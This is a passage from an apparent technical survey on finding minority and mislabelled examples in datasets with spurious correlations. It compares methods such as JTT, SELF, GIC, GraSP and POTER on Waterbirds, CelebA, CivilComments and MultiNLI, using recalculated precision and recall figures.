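On the young and old faces from the previous section, with the same 0.5% of exceptions, DPR classified 76.8% of the exceptions in the test set correctly, compared with 55.9% for standard training. DPR's accuracy on these exceptions fell to 63.4% without random crops, rotations and color changes. Since these alterations do not affect which examples the reference model gets wrong, the final classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of how well the disagreement probability finds exceptions. A plot of the scores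 on colored digits is more direct evidence. The exceptions generally had higher disagreement probabilities than the other images. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the reference model captures the shortcut.

### Do independently trained models disagree?

The most familiar way to obtain several models is to train the same network several times from different random starting values. Researchers call the result a *deep ensemble* and use disagreement among its members as a measure of uncertainty. A common formula is the *mutual information*

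$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $p_m$ contains the probabilities from member $m$ and $\bar p$ is their average. The entropy $H$ is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. Suppose there are three members and three classes. If each member is certain of a different class, the average is uniform and $I$ has its maximum of $\ln 3\approx1.10$. If all three members are unsure and give every class a probability of one third, $I$ is zero. It is also zero if all three are certain of the same wrong class.

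Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested whether shortcuts increase this kind of disagreement. They sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and trained ensembles of three networks. In some training sets, the color of the whole image matched its class, and in others only the color of a single pixel did. They tested the networks on zeros, which none of them had seen. Among the least confident fifth of predictions, the whole-image color pushed mutual information close to its maximum, with each network nearly certain of its own answer. The single pixel had a weaker effect. Without a shortcut, the results varied from image to image, and few images produced complete disagreement.

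This supports a link between shortcuts and disagreement, but a minority example differs from an unfamiliar digit. The zeros were uncolored, so the networks had to predict without the cue they had learned. A minority example contains the cue, but the cue points to the wrong class. Three networks that all rely on color would probably agree on that class. Wimmer and colleagues note that a shortcut causes no disagreement if every network learns the same one. When the colored pixel appeared in every training image, their networks began to agree again later in training.

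Research on simplicity bias gives reason to expect such agreement. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with joined digits and photographs, ensembles relied on the digit just as single networks did. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a related problem in models that process graphs, such as road or social networks. The ensemble members started from independent values but converged to nearly the same predictions. On classification tasks, the uncertainty due to disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of its possible maximum, and members continued to agree on shifted data where their errors increased. The paper did not study minority groups, and it links part of the effect to the way graph networks smooth their inputs, so image classifiers may behave differently.

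SELF's early-stop score avoids part of this difficulty because its two models come from different points in the same training run. If reliance on the shortcut rises or falls during training, the models differ in how much they rely on it, which is the difference the score depends on. Independent runs that stop at the same point lack this source of difference.

Another solution is to train models to disagree. D-BAT, a method by Pagliardini and colleagues, trains several models to fit the same labeled data but give different predictions on unlabeled data from another distribution. One model may then rely on the background while another relies on the bird. D-BAT uses disagreement as a training goal, so it produces a set of varied classifiers rather than a set of flagged examples. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) develops a version that does not need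 the separate unlabeled data.

LaBonte and colleagues argue that such methods suit datasets with no minority examples, where a reference model's errors cannot identify any, and that the methods do worse when the dataset contains some. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) includes a test on medical images in which a shortcut held in 99% of the training data. D-BAT's accuracy was 73.2% on the exceptions to the shortcut, compared with 19.5% for JTT, but only 45.4% on the images that followed it. Both of D-BAT's figures had standard deviations of about 15 points. The paper's own method, which uses a group of biased classifiers as its reference model, reached 81.2% on the exceptions and 75.1% on the images that followed the shortcut.

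Losses that reward disagreement can also fail to maximize it. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines losses that train one model to agree with another on one dataset and disagree with it on a second. Counting disagreements directly gives no useful gradient, so researchers minimize a smooth substitute. The paper shows that existing substitutes are inconsistent, meaning that a model can minimize the substitute without maximizing the disagreement, even with unlimited data. So if two models trained this way still agree on an example, that is only weak evidence that no alternative rule would classify it differently.

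## How closely do the flagged sets match the true worst groups?

Liu and colleagues used group labels to check JTT's error sets on four benchmarks. On each, they considered only the group on which standard training gives the lowest accuracy. The error sets contained 67% to 97% of that group, but at most a fifth of the flagged examples belonged to it.

### JTT's error sets on four benchmarks

Recall and precision together determine how much of the data JTT flagged. The number of worst-group examples in the flagged set equals the group's size times the recall, and also the size of the flagged set times the precision. Setting the two equal gives

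$$\text{flagged share}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\text{group's share of the data}}{\text{precision}}.$$

On Waterbirds, JTT flagged 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the flagged set, so the set had about 257 images, or 5% of the training data. On MultiNLI, the same calculation gives a flagged set of about 61,000 sentence pairs, or 30% of the data.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from published figures, and the others come from Liu and colleagues. The final column gives the precision of a crude alternative, flagging every example in the worst group's class. This always has 100% recall, but it requires knowing which class contains the worst group.

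| Benchmark | Worst group | Share of data | Recall | Precision | Flagged share | Precision of flagging the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5% | 5.0% |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% | 5.7% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments mentioning Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 11% | about 8% |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with a negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 30% | 2.9% |

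JTT's error set is nearly four times as precise as the class label on Waterbirds, but less than twice as precise on CelebA. On CivilComments, the two are about equally precise. On MultiNLI, flagging every neutral pair would have given higher precision and recall than JTT.

The CivilComments error set seems to be nearly the same as the set of toxic comments. Each makes up about 11% of the data. In the 16-group version, every toxic group has an enrichment of about 8.5, whichever identity the comments mention, and every non-toxic group has an enrichment below 0.1. A reference model that called every comment non-toxic would produce almost the same pattern, with an enrichment of 8.8 for each toxic group. Creager and colleagues selected such a model when they tuned EIIL on this dataset.

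On MultiNLI, the errors are spread across all six groups. About 96% of the flagged pairs contain no negation word, compared with 93% of all training pairs. The enrichment is 2.2 for neutral pairs with a negation but only 1.14 for entailments with a negation, the smallest group. JTT's recall of the worst group is 67.1%, a little over twice the 30% expected from a random sample of the same size.

Liu and colleagues observe that a group's enrichment tends to rise as the standard model's test accuracy on it falls. This holds for all six groups in MultiNLI but not for every group in CivilComments, where toxic and non-toxic comments that mention Black people have the same test accuracy, 74.6%, but enrichments of 8.53 and 0.07, respectively. The test accuracies come from a fully trained model and the error set from one that stopped early, and the two models can fail on different groups.

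CVaR DRO selects the highest-loss examples afresh at every step, so it has no fixed flagged set to compare with the true worst group. Liu and colleagues examined its selections throughout training on Waterbirds and found that they sometimes included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. They reported precision between 1% and 10%. The upper figure cannot be right for the full training set, because even if the selection included all 56 waterbirds on land, they would make up only 5.8% of the 959 selected images. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the selection fell steadily during training.

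### Which images JTT flags on Waterbirds

Liu and colleagues' enrichment figures allow a rough reconstruction of the rest of the Waterbirds error set. A group's enrichment times its share of the training data gives its share of the flagged set. For landbirds on water, this is $6.97\times3.8\%=26.5\%$, or about 68 of the 257 images. The same calculation gives about 136 waterbirds on water, and about 4 landbirds on land remain. The paper does not list these counts, which are estimates from rounded figures.

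More than half of the error set therefore comes from a majority group, which a reference model would classify correctly if it used only the background. Liu and colleagues suggest class imbalance as the reason. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so an uncertain model tends to predict "landbird". In the reconstructed set, JTT flagged 17% of all waterbirds and 2% of all landbirds.

Imbalance has a larger effect on CelebA, where 15% of the people are blond. By the same calculation, about 76% of the error set is blond women, another group that follows the correlation. Blond men make up 9.4% and non-blond men about 13%.

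### One worst group or every minority group?

Papers differ on what a flagged set should contain, and the choice can change a result completely. Liu et al. and Zhu et al. grade against the single worst group, while Kumar grades against both minority groups in Waterbirds. The two kinds of figures are comparable only after conversion to the same target.

Kumar's blur test flagged 462 training images, of which 169 belonged to a minority group, giving a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%. The table shows this flagged set beside the reconstructed JTT set and gives, in brackets, the share of each group that each method flagged.

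| Group | Training images | JTT's error set (reconstructed) | Blur test |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird, land | 3,498 | 4 (0.1%) | 256 (7.3%) |
| landbird, water | 184 | 68 (37%) | 130 (70.7%) |
| waterbird, land | 56 | 49 (87.5%) | 39 (69.6%) |
| waterbird, water | 1,057 | 136 (13%) | 37 (3.5%) |
| **Total** | **4,795** | **257** | **462** |

Which method looks better depends on the target:

| Target | Measure | JTT | Blur test |
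|---|---|---|---|
| waterbirds on land | precision | 19% | 8% |
| | recall | 88% | 70% |
| both minority groups | precision | 46% | 37% |
| | recall | 49% | 70% |

JTT does better on both measures if the target is only waterbirds on land. If the target also includes landbirds on water, the blur test finds far more of it, although its precision is still lower. JTT's false alarms are nearly all waterbirds on water, while most of the blur test's are landbirds on land. The blur test flags only 7.3% of the landbirds on land, but that group is so large that its 256 flagged images outnumber the 169 from the two minority groups combined.

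The comparison is rough because the two reference models were trained differently. JTT's model used a very low learning rate and a heavy penalty on large parameters, and stopped training after 60 epochs, while Kumar's model had finished training.

Even within one paper, recall can depend heavily on which single group counts as the worst. Standard training does almost equally badly on both minority groups in Waterbirds. If landbirds on water were the worst group in another run, the same 257 flagged images would have a recall of 37% instead of 87.5%.

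CelebA is the most extreme case. Its non-blond women also count as a minority group, but their enrichment is only 0.01, so JTT flagged fewer than 100 of the 71,629. JTT's recall is about 2% across both minority groups, compared with 94.7% for the worst group alone. The worst group is the more useful target here, because standard training already classifies 95.1% of non-blond women correctly.

Project-Probe-Aggregate, which removes the class from CLIP's image features before training its reference model, has the highest precision on Waterbirds for a single worst group. Zhu and colleagues compared it with two other methods, using the same CLIP model:

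| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 80.4% | 44.3% |
| JTT | 78.6% | 24.1% |
| Errors of CLIP without further training | 46.4% | 15.6% |

The recall figures correspond to 45, 44 and 26 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so Project-Probe-Aggregate found one more than JTT. Its main advantage is that it flagged about 100 images to find them, while JTT flagged about 180.

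A set that small must miss most of the 240 images in the two minority groups. Even if every flagged image that was not a waterbird on land had been a landbird on water, the set would contain only about 43% of them. The less precise blur test would be more useful to someone who wants to find all the exceptions to a shortcut.

### Results on balanced data

Precision also depends on the mix of groups in the data, so results look better on balanced test sets than they would on skewed training data. On the Waterbirds test images, the neural classification tree of Garg and colleagues sent 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land to the hard node of their own class. It sent 92.3% of landbirds on land and 89.5% of waterbirds on water to the easy nodes.

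These figures measure recall, and the precision they imply depends heavily on the group proportions in the data. On the test set, where backgrounds are balanced, at least 91% of the images in the hard nodes would belong to a minority group. If the same rates applied to a dataset with the training proportions, the hard nodes would contain about 193 minority images and up to 380 majority images, so precision could be as low as about 34%, close to that of the blur test.

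On CelebA, 73% of blond men reached the hard node, and 74.2% of blond women stayed in the easy node. The separation was less complete on a set of skin-lesion images in which colored patches appear mostly on benign lesions. The easy node for benign lesions received 99.7% of those with a patch, but only 47.3% of those without one reached the hard node. Images without a patch make up 52% of the training data, so the model had many examples from which to learn them early.

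LaBonte and colleagues measured how much worst-group data SELF's four scores select from the held-out set. Their target, again a different one, includes both minority groups on Waterbirds, blond men on CelebA, toxic comments that mention an identity on CivilComments, and entailment and neutral pairs with a negation on MultiNLI. The table gives the percentage of selected examples that belong to the target, averaged over three runs and rounded to whole numbers.

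| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole held-out set) | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Misclassification | 45% | 25% | 51% | 4% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 45% | 7% | 37% | 20% |
| Dropout disagreement | 55% | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| Early-stop disagreement | 67% | 2% | 24% | 4% |

LaBonte and colleagues describe these results as the first empirical evidence that disagreement selects extra worst-group data. The evidence is good for early-stop disagreement on CivilComments, where the worst-group share rises from 7% to 24%, and for dropout disagreement on CelebA, where it rises from 1% to 13%. It is weak for early-stop disagreement on CelebA, where the share rises only from 1% to 2%. On every benchmark except Waterbirds, at least one error-based score selected a larger share of the target than either disagreement score.

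Waterbirds is the exception, but it is the least informative case. Half of its held-out images belong to a minority group, so no score could have an enrichment above 2. Both scores based on errors selected slightly fewer minority images than a random choice would. Selecting $n=500$ of the 600 images limits the minority share to between 40% and 60%, so the 67% for early-stop disagreement must come from a smaller selection.

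The table does not give SELF's recall, but the size of CelebA's held-out set implies an upper limit. The set contains about 92 blond men. If SELF had selected 500 images by misclassification, a 25% share would have been 125 blond men, more than the set contains. It must therefore have selected 100 images or fewer, including at most 25 blond men, or 27% of those available. JTT's recall on the CelebA training data was 94.7%, but it flagged about 14,000 images. Low recall matters less for SELF because it is designed to find a few useful examples to label.

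### GIC: predicting the spurious attribute

All the flagged sets described so far mix minority examples with others the model finds difficult. Han and Zou (2024) try to avoid this in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* by training a classifier to predict the spurious attribute itself. Their method, GIC (group inference via data comparison), combines each example's class and predicted attribute into an inferred group.

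The attribute is unlabeled, so GIC looks for something that predicts the class well in the training data but has a different relationship with the class in a second dataset. This *comparison data* must contain a different mix of groups. For example, a bird's shape indicates its class equally well in any collection of photographs, but the background may predict the class in one collection and not in another.

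Let $\hat y_s$ be the predicted attribute and $y$ the class, with "tr" for the training data and "c" for the comparison data. GIC minimizes

$$H(y^{\text{tr}},\hat y_s^{\text{tr}})-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y^{\text{tr}}\mid\hat y_s^{\text{tr}})\,\|\,P(y^{\text{c}}\mid\hat y_s^{\text{c}})\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the class and the predicted attribute, which is small when the two agree. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, favors an attribute whose link to the class differs between the datasets. With $\gamma=0$, GIC trains an ordinary classifier to predict the class and infers groups from that classifier's errors.

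Waterbirds shows how the second term works. In the training data, waterbirds appear in 85% of the images with water and 1.6% of the images with land. In the balanced validation set that Han and Zou use for comparison, they appear in 22% of each. Averaged over the training images, the divergence is about 0.37 for a perfect background classifier and zero for a perfect bird classifier, because the predicted bird always matches the class in both datasets. The background predicts the class less accurately than the bird does, which adds about 0.17 to the first term. With $\gamma=10$, the value used for Waterbirds, the second term favors the background by 3.7, far more than the first term favors the bird, so GIC's objective favors the background overall.

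If the comparison data has no class labels, GIC compares the distributions of image features instead. Han and Zou prove that, under their assumptions, this gives a lower bound on the original divergence. On colored digits, they found that several thousand unlabeled images worked better than up to 1,000 labeled ones.

Han and Zou compared the minority groups inferred by GIC with those inferred from a standard model's errors and by EIIL. GIC's recall was above 80% on three of their four datasets (colored digits, CelebA and CivilComments) and between 60% and 80% on the fourth, Waterbirds. Its recall was higher than that of the other two methods, and its precision was also higher on almost all the datasets.

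The result on CelebA is hard to attribute to the comparison, because the training and validation sets have almost the same mix of groups. In the training data, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond, compared with 25.2% and 2.2% in the validation data. For a perfect gender classifier, the divergence would be about 0.0002, less than a thousandth of the value on Waterbirds, so the second term could do little to steer GIC towards gender. Han and Zou acknowledge that without a difference in group mix, chance determines whether this term favors the spurious or the core feature. They think GIC still tends to learn the spurious feature first because it correlates with the class, the same tendency that error-based methods use.

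If no suitable second dataset exists, GIC can construct one from the training data by sampling equally from a standard model's errors and its correct predictions. On colored digits, once each of these two samples reached about 10% of the training set, GIC predicted the color about as accurately as with separate validation data. This version depends on the errors being rich in minority examples, so it refines error-based flagging rather than replacing it.

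GIC groups images by how they look, even when that conflicts with the official label. Han and Zou call this *semantic consistency*. On CelebA, 91.7% of GIC's mistakes were women, many with short hair or hats, whom it classed as men. The rest were men, typically with long hair, whom it classed as women. On Waterbirds, 71.3% of the mistakes were water backgrounds that it classed as land, often because they contained trees or a green pond.

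Some of these mistakes may therefore reflect the labels as much as the method. A pond surrounded by trees counts as water in Waterbirds, but a bird classifier may well treat it as forest. That classifier would then find a waterbird in front of the pond as difficult as one on land. Flagging the image lowers the measured precision, even though the method is supposed to find such images. On CelebA, the same tendency makes the inferred groups much less accurate. The training data has more than 16 times as many blond women as blond men, so if GIC classed just 6% of the blond women as men, it would add about as many women to the inferred group as there are blond men in the data.

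### Grouping images by what the model looks at

Another way to infer groups is to examine which parts of an image a model uses. An *attribution map* scores each pixel by its contribution to a prediction. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) clusters these maps across many images, in the hope that images the model classifies using a shortcut and images it classifies using the core feature fall into separate clusters. A person can then inspect each cluster and give all its images the same group label. Unlike an error set, a cluster of maps can show what the shortcut is, for example if all the maps highlight the same corner.

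Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this approach on small training and validation sets where the shortcuts almost always held and minority examples were extremely rare. They ran each correction method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They concluded that SpRAy performs poorly when the features are complex or the groups are severely imbalanced.

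Delzer and Bender also write that, apart from manual annotation, they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for finding the groups. They overlook the error-based methods, even though their review of earlier work includes JTT. SpRAy can miss rare minority examples because a handful of unusual maps may be too few to form their own cluster. An error-based method can still flag a single minority image if its reference model misclassifies it, but ordinary mistakes may greatly outnumber that image in the flagged set.

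## Can minority examples be told apart from mislabelled ones?

Errors alone cannot separate minority examples from mislabelled ones, because the predictions of a reference model that follows the shortcut differ from the recorded label in both cases. It predicts "landbird" for a waterbird on land, and also for a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird. The second prediction is right, but it still counts as an error. JTT would repeat both images, although the mislabelled one trains its final model to classify a landbird as a waterbird.

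*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) points out that some methods for training with wrong labels ignore the highest-loss examples, the same ones JTT emphasizes. Minority and mislabelled examples also behave alike later in training. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes how models fit minority examples as memorization, by analogy with mislabelled ones, and traces it to a small set of neurons.

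### How wrong labels dilute the error set

The earlier Bayes calculation assumed 10,000 examples, including 500 minority examples that broke the shortcut, and a model that departed from the shortcut 2% of the time. Minority examples made up 72% of the model's errors. Now suppose that there are two possible labels, that annotators gave the wrong one to a random 5% of the examples, and that the model's predictions didn't change.

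| Examples | Number | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct label | 9,025 | 180.5 |
| Majority, wrong label | 475 | 465.5 |
| Minority, correct label | 475 | 465.5 |
| Minority, wrong label | 25 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,112** |

Minority examples now make up only 42% of the errors. The error set contains as many mislabelled majority examples as correctly labelled minority ones, because the share of wrong labels equals the share of examples that break the shortcut.

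The usual precision figure would hide this. An example's group depends on its recorded label, so a landbird on land recorded as a waterbird counts as a waterbird on land. By that count, 931 of the 1,112 errors are minority examples, a precision of 84%. Wrong labels therefore make the flagged set look better while its real quality falls:

| Wrong labels | True minority share of errors | Precision measured from recorded labels |
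|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 72% |
| 1% | 63% | 75% |
| 5% | 42% | 84% |
| 10% | 29% | 89% |
| 20% | 16% | 94% |

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which up to 40% of people's labels for images were wrong. Even a low error rate matters when the minority group is tiny. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels. If annotators had recorded 1% of the landbirds on land as waterbirds, they would have put about 35 landbirds in the group labelled as waterbirds on land, which has only 56 images.

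Some noisy benchmarks do not pose this problem. In the colored digits that Creager and colleagues used to test EIIL, a quarter of the labels were wrong, yet color matched the recorded label 85% of the time. Color can match that often only if it depends on the recorded label and not just on the digit, so a model that follows color is no more likely to contradict a wrong label than a right one. Good results on that dataset are weak evidence that a method can handle ordinary annotation mistakes.

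### The examples that SELF could not fit

Ranking examples by loss can put mislabelled ones ahead of minority ones. In the earlier disagreement example, one model gave a waterbird on land a 0.46 probability of being a waterbird, for a loss of 0.8. It gave a waterbird on water a probability of 0.94. If the second bird were mislabelled as a landbird, that label would have a probability of 0.06, for a loss of 2.8. The loss is higher because both the bird and the background contradict the wrong label, whereas only the background contradicts the minority image's label. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) makes this objection to SELF's misclassification scores.

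LaBonte and colleagues' results fit this objection, though they have other explanations. After SELF had finetuned the last layer on the selected examples, the team measured accuracy on those same examples:

| How SELF chose the examples | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 90.6% | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| Misclassification | 25.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 28.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
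| Dropout disagreement | 98.7% | 50.9% | 68.3% |
| Early-stop disagreement | 79.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% |

On Waterbirds, every method had accuracy above 91%. On the two language datasets, the final layer could fit more than half of the examples chosen by disagreement, but hardly any of those chosen by misclassification. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that fitting the misclassified examples requires changing the features.

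That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The fully trained model got most of these examples wrong before finetuning, so an accuracy near zero may only mean that the last layer barely changed. Finetuning on the language datasets lasted 500 steps, and the team chose the learning rate by worst-group validation accuracy, which may have favored a rate too low to fit the examples. The standard version of BERT supplies 768 features to the last layer, and SELF selected at most 500 examples. With more features than examples, a linear layer can usually fit any labels if it trains for long enough.

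If the examples really are hard to fit, their labels may be wrong, they may be difficult (a sarcastic comment, for instance), or the network may never have learned the features they require. The worst-group results don't show which explanation is right. On MultiNLI, the main comparison gives 72.2% and 73.3% for the two misclassification scores, compared with 69.2% for standard training. That gain would be unlikely if the examples were mostly mislabelled. But an appendix table gives 65% and 68% for the same two scores, which would be a loss from 69.2%.

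The most direct test would be to have people check the labels of the selected examples. Another would be to finetune the whole network on those examples. If the features were missing, finetuning should also improve accuracy on new minority examples, whereas fitting wrong labels should not. LaBonte and colleagues report neither test.

Disagreement has an advantage because it doesn't use the held-out labels. In the example with 5% of labels wrong at random, about 5% of the examples chosen by disagreement would be mislabelled, compared with 42% of those chosen by error. This assumes that wrong training labels have not affected the two models and that annotators' mistakes are random. If people mostly mislabel ambiguous images, and models disagree about the same images, the mislabelled share of examples chosen by disagreement could be much higher.

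### Self-influence

Another approach starts from a tool for finding wrong labels. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, use a score that estimates how much the loss on a training example would rise if the model had trained without it:

$$I_{\text{self}}(z)=\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\ell$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. A picture of a dog mislabelled "cat" has a high score because a model can fit that label only by training on the picture itself. The other dog pictures would lead the model to predict "dog". A correctly labelled dog picture has a low score because the other dog pictures already lead the model to predict its label.

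On datasets with a shortcut, this score was poor at finding minority examples, with precision mostly below 25%. Jung and colleagues explain that a minority example conflicts with the shortcut but still shares the core feature with the rest of its class, as a seagull in a desert still looks like other seagulls. They therefore compute the score from a model trained for only five epochs with generalized cross-entropy, so that it relies mainly on the shortcut.

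This change raised precision from 31.9% to 92.1% on a set of colored digits where 0.5% did not follow the usual pairing of digit and color. But on corrupted photographs with the same share of exceptions, it lowered precision from 63.3% to 38.3%.

To raise the precision of the flagged set, Jung and colleagues take the 100 highest-scoring examples in each class from each of three separately initialized models and keep only those that all three select. On corrupted photographs with 1% exceptions, one model selected 1,000 images, of which 24.9% were exceptions. Keeping only the 267 images that all three models selected raised this precision to 68.2%, but reduced the number of exceptions found from about 249 to 182, out of roughly 450. On Waterbirds, the precision was 64.3% for the two minority groups together, compared with 46% for the reconstructed JTT set and 37% for Kumar's blur test.

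None of these experiments added wrong labels, which would probably have caused problems. A mislabelled picture has the same wrong label in all three runs, so requiring the runs to agree removes accidental errors but keeps mislabelled examples. The committee of Kim and colleagues has the same weakness.

Making the reference model rely on the shortcut also removes the difference that might have separated minority examples from mislabelled ones. If the model ignores the bird, a waterbird on land gets nearly the same score as a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird. Jung and colleagues did not try comparing the score early in training with the score at the end, which might help because by the end the core feature should support the minority example's label but not the wrong one.

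### GraSP: clustering gradients

Zeng and colleagues also use gradients, but keep the whole vector instead of reducing it to one score. For logistic regression with features $x$, label $y$ (0 or 1) and predicted probability $\hat y$ of class 1, the gradient of an example's loss is

$$(\hat y-y)\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The factor in front is the size of the error, and the vector after it describes the example. Suppose the first feature is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and the second is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. For images recorded as waterbirds ($y=1$), a model that relies mainly on the background might give:

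| Image recorded as a waterbird | $\hat y$ | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.05 | $(-0.05,\,-0.05,\,-0.05)$ |
| waterbird on land | 0.10 | 2.3 | $(-0.90,\,0.90,\,-0.90)$ |
| landbird on land, mislabelled | 0.05 | 3.0 | $(0.95,\,0.95,\,-0.95)$ |

The last two images have similar losses, but the first numbers in their gradients have opposite signs. So gradients can distinguish the two images even when the model makes little use of the bird, if its features still describe the bird.

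The method, GraSP, clusters these gradients within each recorded class using DBSCAN, an algorithm that builds clusters from points with many close neighbors and marks isolated points as outliers. GraSP discards the outliers, treats each cluster as a group, and passes the groups to group DRO.

This works only if mislabelled examples are isolated, and random mistakes may not be. If 2% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped, about 70 landbirds on land would be labelled as waterbirds, more than the 55 or so correctly labelled waterbirds on land. Those 70 images would share a kind of bird, a background and a wrong label, so their gradients could easily form their own cluster. Group DRO would then treat them as a group and give them more weight in training.

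Zeng and colleagues tested GraSP on Waterbirds with 2% of labels flipped and another 3% of images blurred or otherwise altered. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well the inferred groups matched the true ones. GraSP scored 0.745 both with and without the contamination. When they used validation group labels to choose the settings, it scored 0.814 without the contamination and 0.753 with it. They did not report how many of the flipped labels GraSP discarded.

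The effect on worst-group accuracy is unclear. GraSP's published result on contaminated Waterbirds, 68.0% for the worst group and 90.0% on average, matches its CivilComments result to four digits. Another method in the table has the same match, so this is probably a copying error. On an artificial dataset with 5% of labels flipped, GraSP kept a worst-group accuracy of 80%, while standard training fell from 67% to 53%. But all the accuracies in that comparison are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the worst group had as few as 15 test points. GraSP's lead over the best method that did not use DBSCAN or true groups would then be three test points.

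DORO, a simpler remedy that Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2021, discards the examples with the highest losses and emphasizes those with the next highest. On contaminated Waterbirds it reached 66.4%, compared with 52.5% for standard training. Zeng and colleagues object that minority examples can have higher losses than mislabelled ones, in which case DORO discards the examples it is supposed to protect.

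### RAD-UW and wrong group labels

"Noisy labels" can also mean wrong group labels, which affect training differently from wrong class labels. If an annotator labels a forest background as water but labels the bird correctly, the image ends up in the wrong group. A method that relies on group labels will then give the image the wrong weight, but the model still trains on the correct class. With a wrong class label, the image also ends up in the wrong group, and the model trains on the wrong class.

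Group labels inferred by software are often wrong. When Delzer and Bender inferred groups by clustering attribution maps, as few as 20% of the images assigned to a minority group had the correct attribute label.

Stromberg and colleagues designed their method, RAD-UW, for errors of this kind. It fits a linear classifier to a trained network's features with a heavy penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most weights to zero. They hope the few remaining features are the spurious ones, so that the classifier's errors would be minority examples. RAD-UW then trains a second linear classifier on all the data, giving those errors extra weight. When the first classifier instead used a penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but changed by less than half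 a point on Waterbirds.

One experiment compared RAD-UW with methods that use group labels, after up to 20% of the attribute labels had been made wrong. RAD-UW does not use those labels in training, so the errors could not affect its results. The other methods got worse on most datasets, and RAD-UW overtook them at about 10% noise on CelebA, MultiNLI and colored digits. This is a good reason to avoid unreliable group labels, but it is not evidence that RAD-UW can handle wrong class labels.

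Stromberg and colleagues leave that problem to future work and suggest that a loss designed for noisy labels might help. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* argues that such a loss is not enough, because a detector that is robust to wrong labels will predict the correct label for a mislabelled example. That prediction differs from the given label, so the example still enters the error set. The paper proposes correcting the labels first, by spreading labels between examples with similar features.

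### Testing shortcuts and wrong labels together

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, tested label correction and their own method, POTER, on data with both problems. Instead of model errors, POTER uses validation images with correct class and group labels, and takes those from the minority groups as a reference. Within each recorded class, it shifts the weight of the training images onto the reference images in the way that minimizes a total penalty, which depends on the distance between their features. The solution gives each training image a number $f_i$, which is high if extra weight on that image would raise the minimum penalty. The image's training weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are.

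If an image of a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird, it is compared with images of real waterbirds on land. Its background matches but the bird does not, so it should get a low weight. A waterbird on water also gets a low weight, because its background does not match. The mislabelled image will only get a low weight if the features describe the bird well enough, since otherwise the shared background would make it look close to the real waterbirds on land.

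The table gives worst-group accuracy with different shares of training labels flipped at random. AFR gives more weight to high-loss examples when retraining the last layer, and KNN-RAD uses neighboring examples to correct labels before looking for errors.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
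| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

Jo and colleagues attribute AFR's decline to its reliance on loss, which agrees with the calculation above. But group DRO declined just as much, although it is given group labels and doesn't have to infer which examples are in the minority. So part of the damage must come from training on wrong labels, not from flagging the wrong examples.

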